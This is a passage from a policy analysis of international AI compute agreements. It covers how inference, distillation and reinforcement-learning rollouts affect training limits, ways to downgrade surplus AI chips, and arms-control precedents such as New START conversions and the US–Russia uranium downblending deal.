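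Ord points out that the rule has limits. Extra inference helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. With many methods, more computation eventually stops helping. Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount of computation.

Training can raise the plateau. Reflection AI tested its model Beam on software problems at several stages of reinforcement learning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), later versions kept improving over a wider range of reasoning budgets than earlier ones. How much a developer can gain from inference therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training.

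The cost of inference can be modest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten mathematical problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, spending less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

### What 10,000 agents did in 88 hours

In the largest demonstration so far, OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that a fluid flow that starts smoothly need not stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. With a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed can grow without bound in a finite time. The proof resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

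OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. Putting the proof into computer-checked form took another 17 hours. Earlier in the effort, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI executives said the Navier–Stokes work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

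The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per token for each weight it uses. OpenAI has not published the size of the model, but if it uses a trillion weights for each token, the writing took

2 × 10¹² × 1.3 × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The agents also had to read a lot, including each other's messages, which might have multiplied the total by ten. Even then, the whole effort would have used less than 0.3% of the computation in the illustrative training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The reference stock of one million H100-equivalents could do the effort's computation in under two hours at the speed assumed for training, though chips usually run less efficiently when generating text.

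This was not a pure test of what fixed weights can do, because OpenAI was still training the model and moved the agents to a newer version partway through. Its staff also steered the work, moving agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems and passing useful ideas between groups. OpenAI cannot rule out that anonymised data from mathematicians working on related questions had helped to improve its models. The model was also considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best named model, so the result is a poor guide to what 10,000 copies of a weaker model could do.

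### Outputs as training data

A developer can let a strong model work on each problem for a long time, keep the best answers, and train a second model to produce similar answers directly. Researchers call this distillation. The second model learns to produce, with little computation, answers that the first needed a lot of computation to find.

Distillation always needs a later training step, but that step can be small. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each weight, three times as much as running the model. Training a model of 32 billion weights on five million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would therefore take about 10²² FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the illustrative run and roughly the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. If the stronger model that writes the solutions uses a trillion weights per token, writing them takes ten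 times as much computation as training on them.

Developers already use inference to generate training data on a large scale. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build the Olmo 3 family of open models, reports that generating training data on one supercomputer took about 4.9 million chip-hours. Pretraining Beam took about 3.2 million, though on much newer and faster chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) states that very little training can be enough for a model to benefit from longer reasoning and perform significantly better.

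A model can surpass another by learning from answers that the other found only after a long search, but seldom by copying its ordinary answers. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from such searches. It played 25,000 games against itself, and before each move the search ran the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The developers then trained the model to predict the moves the search had favoured, which improved its first guesses, and repeated the process with the improved version.

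Ord thinks a similar cycle of search and training might lead to explosive growth in the abilities of language models. However, most useful work lacks the clear outcome of a Go game, so the method may work only in fields where a computer can check the answers. Each round also needs new weights, so the cycle would stop after the first search if an agreement actually kept every model's weights frozen.

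### Trial answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and learns from its results. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model attempts each task in a batch several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch. The attempts are inference, although their only purpose is to train the model.

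*Divergent Paths* (2026) calculates how one such run divided its FLOP. The model has 8.19 billion weights. Generating an answer takes two FLOP per weight for each token the model reads or writes, and updating takes six for each token it learns from. Generation accounted for 89% of the total, which implies that the model processed about 24 tokens while generating for every token used in an update. For each token used in an update, the computation was therefore:

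- generation: 24.3 × 2 × 8.19 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP (89%)
- update: 1 × 6 × 8.19 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP (11%)

Generation can involve many more tokens than training because agents reread their earlier work at each turn and trainers often discard attempts. If a model solves a task every time, or fails every time, it has nothing to learn from comparing the attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained on computers around the world, reports that discarding such attempts increased the inference needed for each update.

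Generation's share of the FLOP can be much lower. Under the formula in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), it is 25% if the model learns from every token once, or 20% if a second copy of the model also evaluates each answer.

Most published figures count chips instead of FLOP. Reflection AI used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for about four weeks, during which Beam made more than 100 million attempts. Between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated answers for every chip that updated weights. Generation therefore took 5.6 to 6 million chip-hours, nearly twice as many as Beam's pretraining. The table also includes chip counts from *Olmo 3* (2025) for its two reasoning models and from *Qwen-CUA* (2026) for a model that operates a computer.

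| Run | What is counted | Generating answers | Updating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Divergent Paths* | FLOP | 89% | 11% |
| Beam | Chips | 80–84% | 16–20% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Chips | 78% | 22% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Chips | 71% | 29% |
| Qwen-CUA | Chips | 50% | 50% |

Generation looks larger when measured in chips than in FLOP, because a model writes one token at a time and its chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. But chips assigned to updates can also be idle, and in the larger Olmo 3 run they spent 75% of the time waiting for new answers.

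An unusual experiment in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) further blurs the line between training and inference. The researchers trained a small model to suggest ideas to a large one whose weights stayed frozen. To score the suggestions for a single problem, they had the large model write 1,024 answers and a judge assess each one. Nearly all the computation in this training went into running a model that was not being trained.

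In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model that generates the answers changes after every update. A data centre that could run only registered models with fixed weights could therefore produce the first batch of answers but not later batches.

### AI agents doing AI research

AI agents can also propose better training methods, write the code and test it. This does not change the weights of the model they run on, but it can make the next model cheaper to train or more capable. Some improvements need no training. Ansari points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent if developers give it tools, a memory and a good way of dividing up its work, and agents could write that software.

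Developing new training methods does require experiments, but these can be tiny. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gives agents tasks such as reducing the FLOP or memory needed to train a language model with at most 50.3 million weights, without making the model less accurate. In the memory task, one pass through all the training data would take at most 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about six minutes on one H100.

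A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers usually repeat promising experiments on increasingly large models. A limit on training would therefore slow AI research more than it would slow mathematics. The Navier–Stokes agents, for example, needed only to reason, run code and check proofs.

Even so, a moderate speed-up would matter. If agents doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, the computation needed for a given result would fall ninefold in a year instead of threefold. After that year, the reference stock could match the illustrative run in just over three days instead of nearly ten. The violator would still need a large training run at the end, but inspectors would have very little time to notice it.

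### Rules aimed at inference

Scher and Thiergart foresaw in 2024 that agreements might have to cover inference as well as pretraining. They consider monitoring inference critical to many goals but difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all of it. Short projects make monitoring harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues designed the six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but the Navier–Stokes effort lasted less than four days.

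The least targeted rule would cap each country's total inference. Inspectors could enforce it by limiting how many chips were switched on, without reading anyone's questions. But it would restrict every user of AI and do little to stop a determined research project. On the assumptions above, including the tenfold allowance for reading, the Navier–Stokes work would have taken about 2% of what the reference stock can do in 88 hours. Even if a cap cut the stock's work by 90%, the remaining capacity would be enough for several such projects at once. A cap on each project would restrict ordinary users much less, but someone would have to work out which requests belonged to the same project.

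Governments could instead limit who receives the outputs of the strongest models. Companies that rent out chips or models would check their customers' identities, much as banks do. This would be most useful against distillation, because a developer needs many outputs from the stronger model. Checking inference customers would be harder than checking those who rent chips for training, who are few and stay for a long time, because inference requests are short, numerous and often automated. Customers would lose some privacy, and some legitimate users would be turned away.

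Customer checks also depend on the company running the model wanting to comply. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, the case that matters most in an agreement between the United States and China.

A ban on using AI for AI research would address the fourth route. It would also stop useful safety research unless the parties made exceptions, and it would be hard to define, because code that makes a weather simulation run faster on AI chips may make training faster too. Companies could teach their models to refuse such work, but Ansari notes that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, so companies would also need controls outside it. Those controls would have to examine what people were asking, which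 raises the same worries about surveillance as the monitoring in Plan A.

The least burdensome way to address inference used in training is to count it towards training limits. A limit in FLOP would then include the compute used to generate trial answers and synthetic data, as well as the compute used to update the model. Under the split between generation and updates in *Divergent Paths*, a limit that counted only updates would allow a run about nine times larger than the same limit counting both. Developers of permitted models could do less training under the same limit, but they already keep most of the necessary records.

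Deciding which outputs count is difficult. A company may train on conversations that it first generated for customers, or on text from a model that someone else ran. The parties could count the computation against whoever trained on the text, but they would then depend on honest records of where the text came from. The rule would also not affect a project like the Navier–Stokes proof, which needed no training run of its own. Ord objects to counting inference at deployment because a limit on inference has to identify dangerous uses, whereas a limit on training identifies dangerous models.

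Counting generation is worth including in any agreement that limits training, because it adds little burden and closes a large gap. The other rules are burdensome enough that the parties would do better to apply them only to the strongest models.

### A frozen weak model and a frozen strong one

Suppose a data centre has enough chips to answer ten million ordinary requests at once. If it runs a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 10,000 times the usual computation on each request, it can answer only 1,000 at a time. By Ord's rule, those answers would be about as good as those of a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, provided the task was easy to check and the weaker model had not reached its plateau. A data centre running the stronger model could give answers of that quality to all ten million requests, or use the extra computation to give even better answers to fewer requests.

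The weaker model would also be a worse teacher and researcher. The premise that inference is safe is therefore roughly right for a model well behind the leading ones, except on narrow tasks where a computer can recognise a good answer. The premise is wrong for a model like the one that solved Navier–Stokes. Freezing that model would stop it from improving, but its owner would still have a research workforce of thousands that could produce new results within days.

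A low limit on new training, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would not remove this risk, because companies could still run the models they had already trained. Replacing the chips with ones designed only for inference would not help either, since a strong model could run on those too. The parties would have to decide which existing models the surplus chips may run. They could leave weaker models largely unrestricted, and either ban the strongest or allow them only for approved customers, with a cap on each project. If the parties took longer to sign, the existing models covered by these rules would be stronger.

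## Reducing what a chip can do instead of destroying it

Under permitted use, chips keep the ability to train a large model, and the other parties rely on inspectors to notice if the owner trains one. Downgrading the chips would remove part of that ability in advance. They would still do useful work, and inspectors would have less to look for. The protection this gives the other parties depends on what engineers weaken and how easily the owner could restore it.

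### What engineers can weaken

Engineers could reduce a chip's arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth (how fast it can read its memory) or links to other chips. Training needs fast arithmetic and fast links. Arithmetic speed matters most when a trained model reads a prompt, because the chip processes many tokens at once. Memory bandwidth matters most when the model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one.

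A cut can therefore slow one kind of work much more than another. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated such cuts on the A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. Reducing the cache, a small store of fast memory inside the processor, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by up to 80% and hardly affected writing. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed writing instead and hardly affected prompt reading. They did not simulate training, but training processes many tokens at once, as prompt reading does, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too.

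*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals and found limits on links in five of them, but limits on arithmetic in only two. Scher and Thiergart compared the traffic needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. Each group had to send 812 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A group running the finished model would need at most about 85 kilobytes a second for text, 1.5 million times less.

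To allow for compressed and less frequent updates, Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic, to about 13 megabytes a second. A cap of 125 kilobytes a second per group would still slow that training about a hundredfold. The cap would also inconvenience honest users. Loading Llama through it would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to allow a faster connection from time to time, and the cap might rule out generating images and video.

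Without a useful connection to other chips, a group of 128 H100s could do little. At the speed assumed in the worked example, it would take 226 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft and about 620 years to complete the illustrative 10²⁷ FLOP run.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, doubt that link limits will work for long, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The cap above allows for far more than that. A bigger problem may be that developers now use much of their computation to generate answers to train on, and the cap restricts that work no more than any other inference.

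### Nvidia's chips for China

American export controls have tested downgrading on a large scale. The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. The US government banned its export in October 2023, after about seven months on the market. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast links and plenty of memory but much slower arithmetic.

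| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Links within a server (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the length of the main training stage as 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the computation as about 250 billion operations per token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each H800 averaged about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The worked example assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ for an H100 with full-speed links.

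DeepSeek's engineers achieved this by designing the model around the hardware. V3 consists largely of 256 specialist sections called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The engineers spread the experts over eight servers but sent each token to at most four, which reduced the traffic between servers. They avoided splitting individual layers across chips, a common technique that needs very fast links, and scheduled the remaining communication to happen while the chips were calculating. The workaround used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks to move data, leaving fewer for calculation.

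*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours in total, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Most of that gap comes from the model's design rather than the chips' links. V3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so it needs about a tenth of the computation.

DeepSeek's result is good evidence that halving the bandwidth between chips inside a server hardly slows a capable team, but it is weak evidence about the much deeper cuts a treaty might require. The H800 kept its full connection to the network between servers, at up to 50 gigabytes a second per chip, while Scher and Thiergart's cap would allow each chip about a fifty-millionth of that.

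The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reports that it is about 20% faster at inference. This is because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token, and the H20 reads memory faster. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, reading all the weights takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds per token and an H20 17.5. The arithmetic takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so its slow processor adds little delay.

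This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once and use them to compute every user's next token. With more than about 44 users at a time, the H20's arithmetic would take longer than the H100's reading, so the H100 would be faster. Long conversations would raise that number, because the chip must also read each user's earlier text from memory. An owner of chips downgraded this way could serve each customer well, but each chip would serve fewer customers.

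The H20 was also good enough for some training. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, trained its Hunyuan-Large model with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model's published code mentions H20s. American rules prohibited clusters of more than about 2,700 H20s in China. The Institute for Progress calculates that training within that limit would have taken four to nine months, and infers that Tencent very likely exceeded the limit. The evidence is circumstantial, since the instructions published with the code cover only the later fine-tuning.

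Since then, Washington has focused less on weakening each chip and more on who gets chips and how many. It halted H20 exports in April 2025 and let them resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's full arithmetic speed and more memory. Phillips-Robins (2025) argues in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number sold matters far more than the model. With unlimited sales, the American lead in installed computing power might have fallen from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. The November 2026 rule against renting chips abroad also concerns who gets to use chips.

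Chinese developers have kept producing powerful models, but they consistently tell reporters that a shortage of chips is their main handicap. Moderate downgrades therefore seem to have slowed them mostly by reducing what each chip can do. If an agreement downgraded chips without limiting their number, owners would have a reason to make up the difference with more chips.

### Four ways to make the change

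The quickest way to limit a chip is to change its firmware, the basic software built into a device. A related method is to require the chip to renew a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later for a fee. Al Ramiah and colleagues think firmware licences for AI chips could be ready within a year, but rate their resistance to tampering as low.

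Such limits can be bypassed, as happened with Nvidia's gaming cards. In 2021 miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up the cards, so Nvidia added a limiter that roughly halved their mining speed. The company said that the driver, firmware and chip checked one another to keep the limit in place. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit for one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. A government would have physical possession of the chips and much more money and skill than these miners, who were private customers hoping for a modest profit.

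A firmware limit also depends on who controls the signing key. Chips generally accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an American government that wanted its chips back at full speed could order Nvidia to sign a new version. China would have little reason to trust a limit that an American company could remove. Engineers could design chips to require approval from several governments, but Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets others switch off their computers.

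Fuses can limit a chip more permanently than software because a blown fuse cannot be reset. They are microscopic connections inside the chip that an electric current can burn through, and manufacturers already use them to store security keys. Engineers could blow fuses in an installed chip only if its designers had included suitable ones. Inspectors would also need the design files, because a speed test can show that a chip is slow but not whether a fuse or software is slowing it.

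Removing parts is the easiest change to see. Technicians can take out network cards, cables and switches, and inspectors can photograph the empty slots. Memory is harder to remove, because an H100's memory is in the same package as its processor and taking it out would probably ruin the chip. An owner can replace removed parts with spares, so the parties would have to destroy the removed parts and track sales of new ones.

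Finally, manufacturers could build chips that can run models but not train them. Some existing inference chips lack the operations that training uses to calculate changes to the weights. Scher and Thiergart think this would stop most companies from training models on them, but that a capable state could probably find a workaround. They warn that a chip no state could use for training may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible" to build, and that developing and testing one would take at least two years.

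The rankings below are rough judgements, with 1 the hardest to undo or the easiest to verify.

| Method | Hardest to undo | Easiest to verify | Works on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only design | 1 | 3 | No |
| Blown fuses | 2 | 2 | Only if designers provided for it |
| Removed parts | 3 | 1 | Yes, for links |
| Firmware or licence | 4 | 4 | Yes, with the manufacturer's help |

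Inference-only chips rank third for verification because inspectors would have to rule out every workaround, including ones nobody has invented yet. Firmware ranks last because a test shows only how the chip is set that day.

### Why installed chips are harder to change

The methods that are hardest to undo work best on chips that have not been made yet, but surplus chips already exist. A designer can put a limit deep inside a new processor, where an owner could hardly remove it without destroying the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. On a finished chip, engineers can change only the settings that the designers left adjustable, or add an external device. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that an owner may find an added device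 easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one. They suggest sealing the chip and the device in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or disables the chip if someone opens it. Technicians would have to fit an enclosure to every surplus chip.

New designs would take years to make a difference, though. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add such controls to all the leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The second figure assumes that companies keep buying new chips at the recent pace, so a cap on production would delay the benefits of better designs.

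Scher and Thiergart expect limits on the links between groups of chips to take less than two years, because engineers could adapt existing network equipment and inspectors could check it with visits and cameras. For chips already in surplus when an agreement takes effect, removing network equipment is the only one of these changes that could begin at once without the manufacturer's help.

### The dispute over converted bombers and submarines

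New START let the United States and Russia stop counting a bomber or missile launcher toward the treaty's limits by destroying it or by converting it so it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The US Navy disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, and the Air Force converted some of its B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia announced that it had met them but disputed the American figures, saying it could not confirm that 56 Trident tubes and 41 B-52Hs could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. If the 56 tubes were restored, their missiles would carry about 246 warheads, nearly a sixth of the treaty's limit of 1,550. This assumes the average load that the Federation of American Scientists estimated for one submarine in 2017, which was 88 warheads on 20 missiles. The United States replied that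 its conversions complied with the treaty, which did not require them to be irreversible.

Later events showed that Russia was right to think the bombers could be changed back. In August 2024 the Air Force estimated that restoring some of them would cost only $4.5 million, according to *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024). Nautilus Institute's *After New START* counts 30 converted bombers in the active fleet, so the cost would be about $150,000 each if the estimate covered them all. A law signed in December 2024 authorised the Air Force to restore them once the treaty lapsed. After it expired in February 2026, the Air Force was ready to make all 76 of its B-52Hs nuclear-capable if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*.

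None of this proves that the United States broke the treaty, because the two governments had agreed to allow conversion without agreeing on how long it had to last. A chip agreement should state how long a downgrade must last, and a downgrade should count only if both sides accept beforehand that it will last that long. They could test a proposed method by letting each side's engineers choose some of the other's converted chips at random and try to restore them. If the engineers succeeded in less than, say, 90 days, the method would not count. The test would be imperfect, because the company that designed a chip would know better than any foreign engineer how to restore it. Requiring the designer to hand over the relevant plans would improve the test, but Nvidia and Huawei would both resist that.

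### When downgrading is the better choice

Suppose engineers permanently cut the arithmetic speed of the reference stock to 15% of its original level, as in the H20. The table shows how many days the illustrative run would take, on the same assumptions as before.

| Treatment of the reference stock | No new chips | 100,000 new chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Left at full capability | 29 | 28 |
| Stored, 60 days to reinstall | 89 | 79 |
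| Links removed, 90 days to replace | 119 | 102 |
| Arithmetic permanently cut to 15% | 193 | 95 |
| Destroyed | Never | 133 |

Both downgrades delay a violator longer than storage does, and the owner can still use the chips to run models that answer questions in the meantime. But this advantage over storage depends on how long the owner would need to undo the downgrade. If no new chips arrive and the owner can restore full arithmetic speed in r days, the run takes about 29 + 0.85r days. The downgrade therefore delays a violator longer than storage only if undoing it takes more than about 71 days. If engineers could remove a firmware limit in two weeks, the run would take only 41 days.

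Removing the links has a similar threshold of about 60 days. Network equipment is probably easier to buy or hide than AI chips, so the parties should not assume 90 days without checking how much each country has in stock.

Destruction still gives the most protection if chip production stops. If production continues, destruction gains only 31 to 38 days over these two downgrades, and the owner loses all use of the chips, so downgrading is easier to justify.

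The choice of downgrade also depends on the size of the forbidden run. Even with its arithmetic cut to 15% of full speed, the reference stock would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours, so slower arithmetic would do almost nothing to enforce a limit that low. Cutting the links would stop the chips from working together on one run, so an agreement with a low limit should cut the links and leave arithmetic speed unchanged. Neither downgrade would do much to limit capability gains from inference, so the parties would still need rules on which models the chips may run.

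## Turning weapons uranium and plutonium into reactor fuel

A permanent downgrade would leave a chip useful while removing part of what makes it dangerous. The United States and Russia did something similar with weapons uranium between 1993 and 2013, turning 500 tonnes of it into fuel for American power stations. Each also promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, but they disagreed over the method, and Russia withdrew from the agreement in October 2025.

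### The uranium purchase

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of an element that differ in weight but are chemically almost identical. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb or an ordinary reactor, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90% uranium-235, while power stations need only 4 to 5%. Downblending means mixing weapons uranium with uranium that contains much less uranium-235 until the mixture reaches the level reactors use.

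The Soviet Union made more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for its weapons. In October 1991, as the country was breaking up, the physicist Thomas Neff proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy fuel made from this uranium. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), a history of the project by a State Department adviser, begins with this proposal. The United States and Russia signed a six-page agreement in February 1993. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes for use as reactor fuel within 20 years, starting at 10 tonnes a year and later rising to 30.

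Power companies normally pay separately for natural uranium and for its enrichment, which is measured in separative work units (SWU). The first price in the contract was $82.10 per SWU. The fuel from all 500 tonnes would contain about 92 million SWU, so Russia could expect some $7.5 billion for the enrichment, or about $15,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium. The natural uranium in the fuel was worth roughly half as much as the enrichment.

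By the early 2000s, the Russian material met about 45% of US demand for reactor fuel and generated 10% of US electricity. The last shipment arrived in December 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 warheads, which is 25 kilograms each.

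The purchase also helped disarm Ukraine, which had inherited 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union and wanted compensation for the uranium in them. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to send reactor fuel to Ukraine, and Russia repaid it with fuel deliveries to the United States. Timbie considers this compensation crucial to Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons.

The deal still left Russia with a large stock of weapons uranium. *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, estimates that Russia had 720 tonnes at the end of 2011, give or take 120. Two more years of downblending at 30 tonnes a year would have left about 660 tonnes, enough for roughly 26,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each. President Vladimir Putin nevertheless declined to renew the arrangement in 2013, according to Dolzikova (2016).

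### How each side checked the other

The United States needed evidence that the fuel came from weapons. Russia could otherwise have enriched fresh uranium to 4.4% and sold that, collecting the money without using up any weapons material. American experts visited the four Russian plants where workers milled metal weapon parts into shavings, burned the shavings to an oxide, purified the oxide, turned it into a gas and diluted the gas. The experts watched each step, measured enrichment with portable devices and kept copies of the accounts.

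By 2004 the Americans had also installed permanent instruments at two of the three plants that diluted the uranium. The instruments sat on the outside of the pipes, so they did not interrupt production. They exposed the gas to neutrons and gamma rays and measured its response to determine the enrichment and flow of the weapons uranium, the diluting material and the finished product. Russia could make similar visits to USEC, the American company that bought the fuel, and to the five American plants that prepared it for reactors. American monitoring in Russia stopped in October 2013, but the fuel must stay in peaceful use for as long as it exists, according to Oak Ridge Today.

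Inspectors would similarly need to check the origin of chips if an agreement called for downgrading them. An owner could buy slow chips, present them as converted H100s and keep the real H100s. Inspectors would have to test samples from each batch at full speed before engineers slowed the chips, then follow the batch through the conversion.

### Why the sales nearly stopped

Selling the fuel caused more trouble than diluting the weapons uranium. In 1991 American uranium producers and the union for enrichment workers accused the Soviet Union of selling uranium below its fair value. The US government responded in June 1992 by demanding a deposit or bond worth 116% of the value of any uranium imported from Russia. It later exempted the enrichment in fuel made from weapons uranium but still restricted sales of the natural uranium in that fuel.

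When deliveries began in 1995, Russia was therefore paid for only about two thirds of the fuel's value. The natural uranium it was owed piled up unsold at USEC. Russia interrupted its shipments and was nine tonnes of weapons uranium behind schedule by the end of 1998. A settlement in March 1999 restarted deliveries. The US government paid $325 million for the natural uranium from two years of deliveries and promised to keep a large stock off the market for ten years, and three Western companies took options on most of the rest.

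Russia stopped shipments again in May 2000 because a Swiss company to which it owed money was trying to seize Russian assets through American courts. The president protected the payments with an executive order. Meanwhile, USEC, which the government had privatised in 1998, asked for compensation when market prices fell below the price it had promised Russia. It dropped the request after officials began interviewing possible replacements for the company.

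The project survived these disputes because both governments repeatedly intervened. Payment gave Russia a reason to continue, but it also meant that a lawsuit or a fall in prices could halt disarmament. Approved use of chips would depend less on foreign buyers, since the chips' owners could sell computing services at home.

### The mixing sum

Suppose a plant has one tonne of uranium at 90% and adds b tonnes at 1.5% to make fuel at 4.4%. The amount of uranium-235 is the same before and after mixing, so

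1 × 0.90 + b × 0.015 = (1 + b) × 0.044

b = (0.90 − 0.044) ÷ (0.044 − 0.015) ≈ 29.5.

Each tonne of weapons uranium therefore needs about 29.5 tonnes of diluting material and yields 30.5 tonnes of fuel. At the full rate of 30 tonnes of weapons uranium a year, Russia used 885 tonnes of diluting material and produced 915 tonnes of fuel. The full 500 tonnes of weapons uranium yielded about 15,300 tonnes of fuel.

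To meet international fuel standards, Russia diluted its weapons uranium with leftovers from earlier enrichment, which its centrifuges had first raised to 1.5% uranium-235. Natural uranium would have been simpler to use, with 23 tonnes diluting each tonne of weapons uranium, but the weapons uranium contained too much uranium-234 and uranium-236. Uranium-234 is highly radioactive, which makes fuel harder to handle, and uranium-236 absorbs neutrons that a reactor needs.

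That took about 4 million SWU a year, while the finished fuel contained only 5.5 million. This was such an inefficient way to make reactor fuel that Timbie thinks it made sense only for getting rid of weapons uranium.

### How much enrichment the fuel still contains

Downblending does not undo all the work of enrichment. The standard formula for separative work uses a value function for uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

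V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with concentrations f, p and w, the work is

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f).

Balancing the uranium-235, as in the mixing calculation, gives the ratio of feed to product, F ÷ P = (p − w) ÷ (f − w). The table applies these formulas to one kilogram of product.

| Starting material | Product | Left in the waste | Feed needed | Work needed |
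|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4.4% fuel | 0.3% | 10 kg | 6 SWU |
| Natural uranium | 90% weapons uranium | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| 4.4% fuel | 90% weapons uranium | 0.3% | 22 kg | 61 SWU |
| 4.4% fuel | 90% weapons uranium | 2% | 37 kg | 32 SWU |

If a government started with the fuel, about 68% of the enrichment work would already be done, because most of that work goes into reaching the first few per cent of uranium-235. If it had plenty of fuel and was in a hurry, it could roughly halve the remaining work by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, as in the last row.

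Re-enriching the fuel would still take an industrial plant, but Russia had such plants. The centrifuges that provided 4 million SWU a year for diluting material could, with the same effort, have turned fuel back into about 66 tonnes of weapons uranium a year, more than twice the 30 tonnes that Russia was diluting. After rearranging the centrifuges, its engineers could have made enough for one warhead in under four hours.

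Exporting the fuel therefore mattered as much as diluting it. Russia would have had to get thousands of tonnes back from the United States, where reactors were steadily using it up. Dilution did more to protect the material from thieves and from countries without enrichment plants, because no amount of 4.4% uranium can make a nuclear explosion without further enrichment.

### Why plutonium is harder to dispose of

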